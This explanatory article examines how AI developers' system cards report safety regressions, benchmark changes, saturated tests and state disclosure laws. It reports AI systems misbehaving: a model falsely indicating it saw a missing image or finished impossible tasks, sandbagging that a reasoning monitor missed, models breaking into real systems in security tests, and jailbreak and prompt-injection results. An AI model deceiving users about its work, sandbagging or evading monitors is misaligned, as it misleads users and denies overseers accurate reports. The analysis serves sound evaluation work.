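A company whose staff use ChatGPT with search for everyday work can take OpenAI's result as moderate evidence that GPT-5.2 Thinking will make fewer major errors than GPT-5.1. A company building a product that answers specialist questions without search should give more weight to AA-Omniscience and test how often the model gives no answer instead of a wrong one. A regulator could accept OpenAI's claim about ChatGPT-like prompts, but not a broader claim that GPT-5.2 fabricates less.

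### Where fabrication rose in the same card

OpenAI's own tests also show fabrication rising under one condition. The card reports what OpenAI calls deception, meaning responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. Several tests give the model a task it can't properly complete and measure whether its response falsely indicates that it did.

| Test of deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
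|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Question about a missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Deception in ChatGPT traffic fell by almost four fifths. But when OpenAI removed the image from a question and required a strict answer format, such as a single integer, the new model made up an answer almost nine times in ten. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the format, because the model prioritized following the instruction over saying that it couldn't see an image. The strict format can't be the full explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was flexible.

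Readers could not have seen this in the traffic figure. If one conversation in a thousand involves a missing image, an increase of 54.5 points in those conversations adds about 0.05 points to the overall rate. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the separate tests and for saying in the text that failures had increased in some areas.

A card can also change after release. In April 2026, OpenAI added tests of whether a monitor can detect problems by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking overall, with substantial declines in two groups of tests. OpenAI suspects that a flaw in the test explains much of one decline. The other decline was in tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and the cases the monitor missed appeared genuine. The December card did not include these results, so a safety claim should give the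 date of the card it relies on.

### What more recent cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, follows several good practices. OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most people use those. It ran older models alongside the new ones and warned readers against comparing the scores with those in earlier cards. It also added tests for users under 18. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, failed 19% of difficult cases about eating disorders, compared with 37% for the version ChatGPT had used since June. But OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the new and old models on these tests, so the lower rate doesn't establish an improvement.

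The table compares this card with Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which came out in June and September 2026.

| Practice | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 August update | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with separate results | Eight kinds of disallowed content, mental health conversations, risks to teenagers, jailbreaks, prompt injection, factual errors | Harmful requests, self-harm, child safety, influence operations, attacks on agents |
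| Worse results stated | Yes, next to the tables | Yes, including in the summary |
| Earlier versions | Up to four | At least the previous model |
| Uncertainty | Says which differences are statistically significant, but the safety tables have no intervals | Gives a margin of error for some tests |

Both companies state that some results got worse. In the opening summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that changes to the instructions on Claude.ai largely dealt with them. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after models broke into real systems during security tests. In the summary for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise rates its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of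 earlier Sonnet models. These ratings are judgments, not failure rates, but readers can at least see whether the estimated risk rose or fell.

Whether a new model looks safer can depend on which older model it is compared with. In OpenAI's August card, 9.9% of Sol's messages in simulated long conversations about self-harm broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the June version and 14.8% for the May version. Sol's rate was therefore triple June's, which OpenAI calls a statistically significant regression, but a third lower than May's. OpenAI rightly used the June version as its main comparison, because that is the model Sol replaced. A less careful company could have reported only the improvement since May.

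OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users, and that it is investigating why the two results differ. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so 9.9% is not an estimate of how often Sol fails in ordinary use. But the decline is hard to dismiss, because the test's design tends to favor a new model. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and part of any older model's poor result on such cases is due to chance.

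The lack of confidence intervals matters most where OpenAI reports no significant difference. On requests about extremism, Sol's rate of unsafe responses was 9.4%, compared with 5.7% for the June version. All six models' scores in that category are consistent with a test of 53 cases, in which Sol would have failed five and the June version three. The difference would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A test that small can't show whether the models are equally safe, but a reader who sees only "no statistically significant difference" could easily conclude that they are.

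The wording can also hide whether a model got better or worse. OpenAI says that Sol is comparable to the June version "with the exception of gore and disallowed sexual content," and that the smaller model, Luna, is comparable except for gore. Sol did worse in both categories, while Luna did better on gore. Sol's rate of unsafe responses to sexual requests rose from 3.0% to 8.6%, before an additional filter that OpenAI applies in ChatGPT.

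### When the test changes

OpenAI's warning about comparing cards is worth taking seriously. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for GPT-5, shows a major error in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses. The GPT-5.2 card reports a later test that both models took, and gives 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. Someone who compared 4.8% with 5.8% would conclude that major errors had become about a fifth more common, although the later test shows they became about a fifth less common.

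For individual claims, mixing the two tests exaggerates the progress instead. The share of wrong claims would appear to fall from 4.5% to 0.8%, a drop of more than 80%, but the later test alone shows a drop from 1.1% to 0.8%.

Independent testers change their tests as well. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the AI model that grades the AA-Omniscience test. It also replaced the graders of two other tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

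Correcting a small grading error can make a model appear safer even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, but the grader wrongly rejects one in twenty of those correct answers. The model will score 57%, and the three missing points will probably count as false answers. Replacing the grader with an accurate one would then raise the measured accuracy and lower the measured hallucination rate.

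In October, Artificial Analysis also changed the questions, cutting them from 6,000 to 3,000. It says the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, and adds on its results page that most models score lower because of the new questions, not because the models got worse.

Removing easy questions affects each measure differently. Suppose a model answers 3,000 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,000 wrong and abstains on 2,000. The tester then removes 1,500 questions that the model had answered correctly:

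| Measure | 6,000 questions | 4,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 33% |
| False answers, share of all questions | 17% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 33% |
| Net score | 33 | 11 |

Removing questions that a model answered correctly does not change its hallucination rate, because the rate's denominator leaves out correct answers. Such removals therefore could not have caused Gemini 4 Argon's rate to fall from 15% to 4% when the questions changed. The new grader could not have caused it either, because it was already in use when Argon came out. The cause must lie in the other changes, such as new questions or corrections to faulty ones.

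In April 2026, before both changes, the best net score on *AA-Omniscience* was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The best score is now 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon. The 21-point difference doesn't measure progress. Real progress may have been greater, since the new questions lowered most models' scores.

Running the old model on the new test preserves the comparison. If only the grader has changed, the tester can use the new grader to regrade the old model's saved answers. A developer who reruns an older model should also say which version it used. OpenAI's comparisons use the latest versions of its older models, which may behave differently from the original releases.

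### Saturated safety tests

Developers also have to change a safety test when it becomes saturated, meaning nearly every model scores close to the maximum. A saturated test can't show further improvement, and it can make a serious decline look trivial.

OpenAI designed its jailbreak test for GPT-5.2 to keep the average from hiding failures, by removing the examples on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. On the remaining examples, the share of safe responses fell from 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 87.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI found that grading mistakes explained some of this drop and that the rest appeared to be a regression on requests for help with illegal activity.

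If OpenAI had kept nine easy examples for every hard one, the scores would have been about 99.8% and 98.8%, and a reader might have considered both models excellent. In both versions of the test, however, the newer model gives about five times as many unsafe responses. When scores are near 100%, it is better to compare failure rates than success rates.

A high score can also reflect familiarity with the test. GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted 97.8% of one set of prompt injection attacks and 99.6% of another. OpenAI notes that both sets came from the same data it had used for training, so the results don't measure how well the model would resist a new kind of attack. A model may also score well because it recognizes that it is being tested.

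Saturated tests are still useful for catching regressions. If every recent model has passed a test of basic safety, a new model that fails several cases needs attention. But a company shouldn't present another near-perfect score on such a test as evidence that its new model is safer.

Harder tests, by contrast, make failures look more common than they are. OpenAI repeatedly says that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. A developer can give a fuller picture by reporting both results from a hard test, which is sensitive to changes, and an estimate from real use, as OpenAI did for deception.

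### What three state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
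| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028, among other duties |

The New York law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

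California's law comes closest to requiring test results. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law limits catastrophic risk to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Invented citations and poor responses to people at risk of self-harm fall outside that definition.

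None of the duties described here requires a developer to publish old and new failure rates for each type of failure. A developer could meet them and still announce that a model is safer without giving a denominator. The laws could help indirectly if a company promised in its published framework to report regressions by failure type. Outsiders could then hold it to that promise, and an auditor could check the figures against the company's records.

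### The case for short claims

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A list of successful attacks would help attackers, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Independent testers have the same concern. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave tests with private questions more weight in its index to prevent gaming. In the next version, it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%.

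Readers also need summaries. The Fable 5 card is 319 pages long, and the reviewer who wrote *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admits to skipping parts of it. The next card had more than 200 pages, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* focuses mainly on what had changed. Few buyers or legislators will read the cards more closely than someone who reviews them regularly.

Some results are also too uncertain to present as headline figures. In the August card, OpenAI describes its jailbreak results as "directional rather than definitive" because it is still revising the test. Publishing a precise percentage for every failure could give readers more confidence in the numbers than OpenAI has.

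Security is a good reason to withhold prompts and attack methods, but a much weaker one for withholding failure rates. Knowing that a model gave unsafe responses to 9.4% of difficult requests about extremism does little to help an attacker, and OpenAI already publishes such figures. If a rate would reveal a specific weakness that the company has not fixed, the company can share the rate privately with a government tester or an auditor.

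A summary can include bad news, as Anthropic's summaries do. OpenAI could have described GPT-5.2 in two sentences: "On prompts like those in ChatGPT, with web search on, our AI grader found a major factual error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. When we asked about a missing image and required a strict answer format, the new model made up an answer 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3%."
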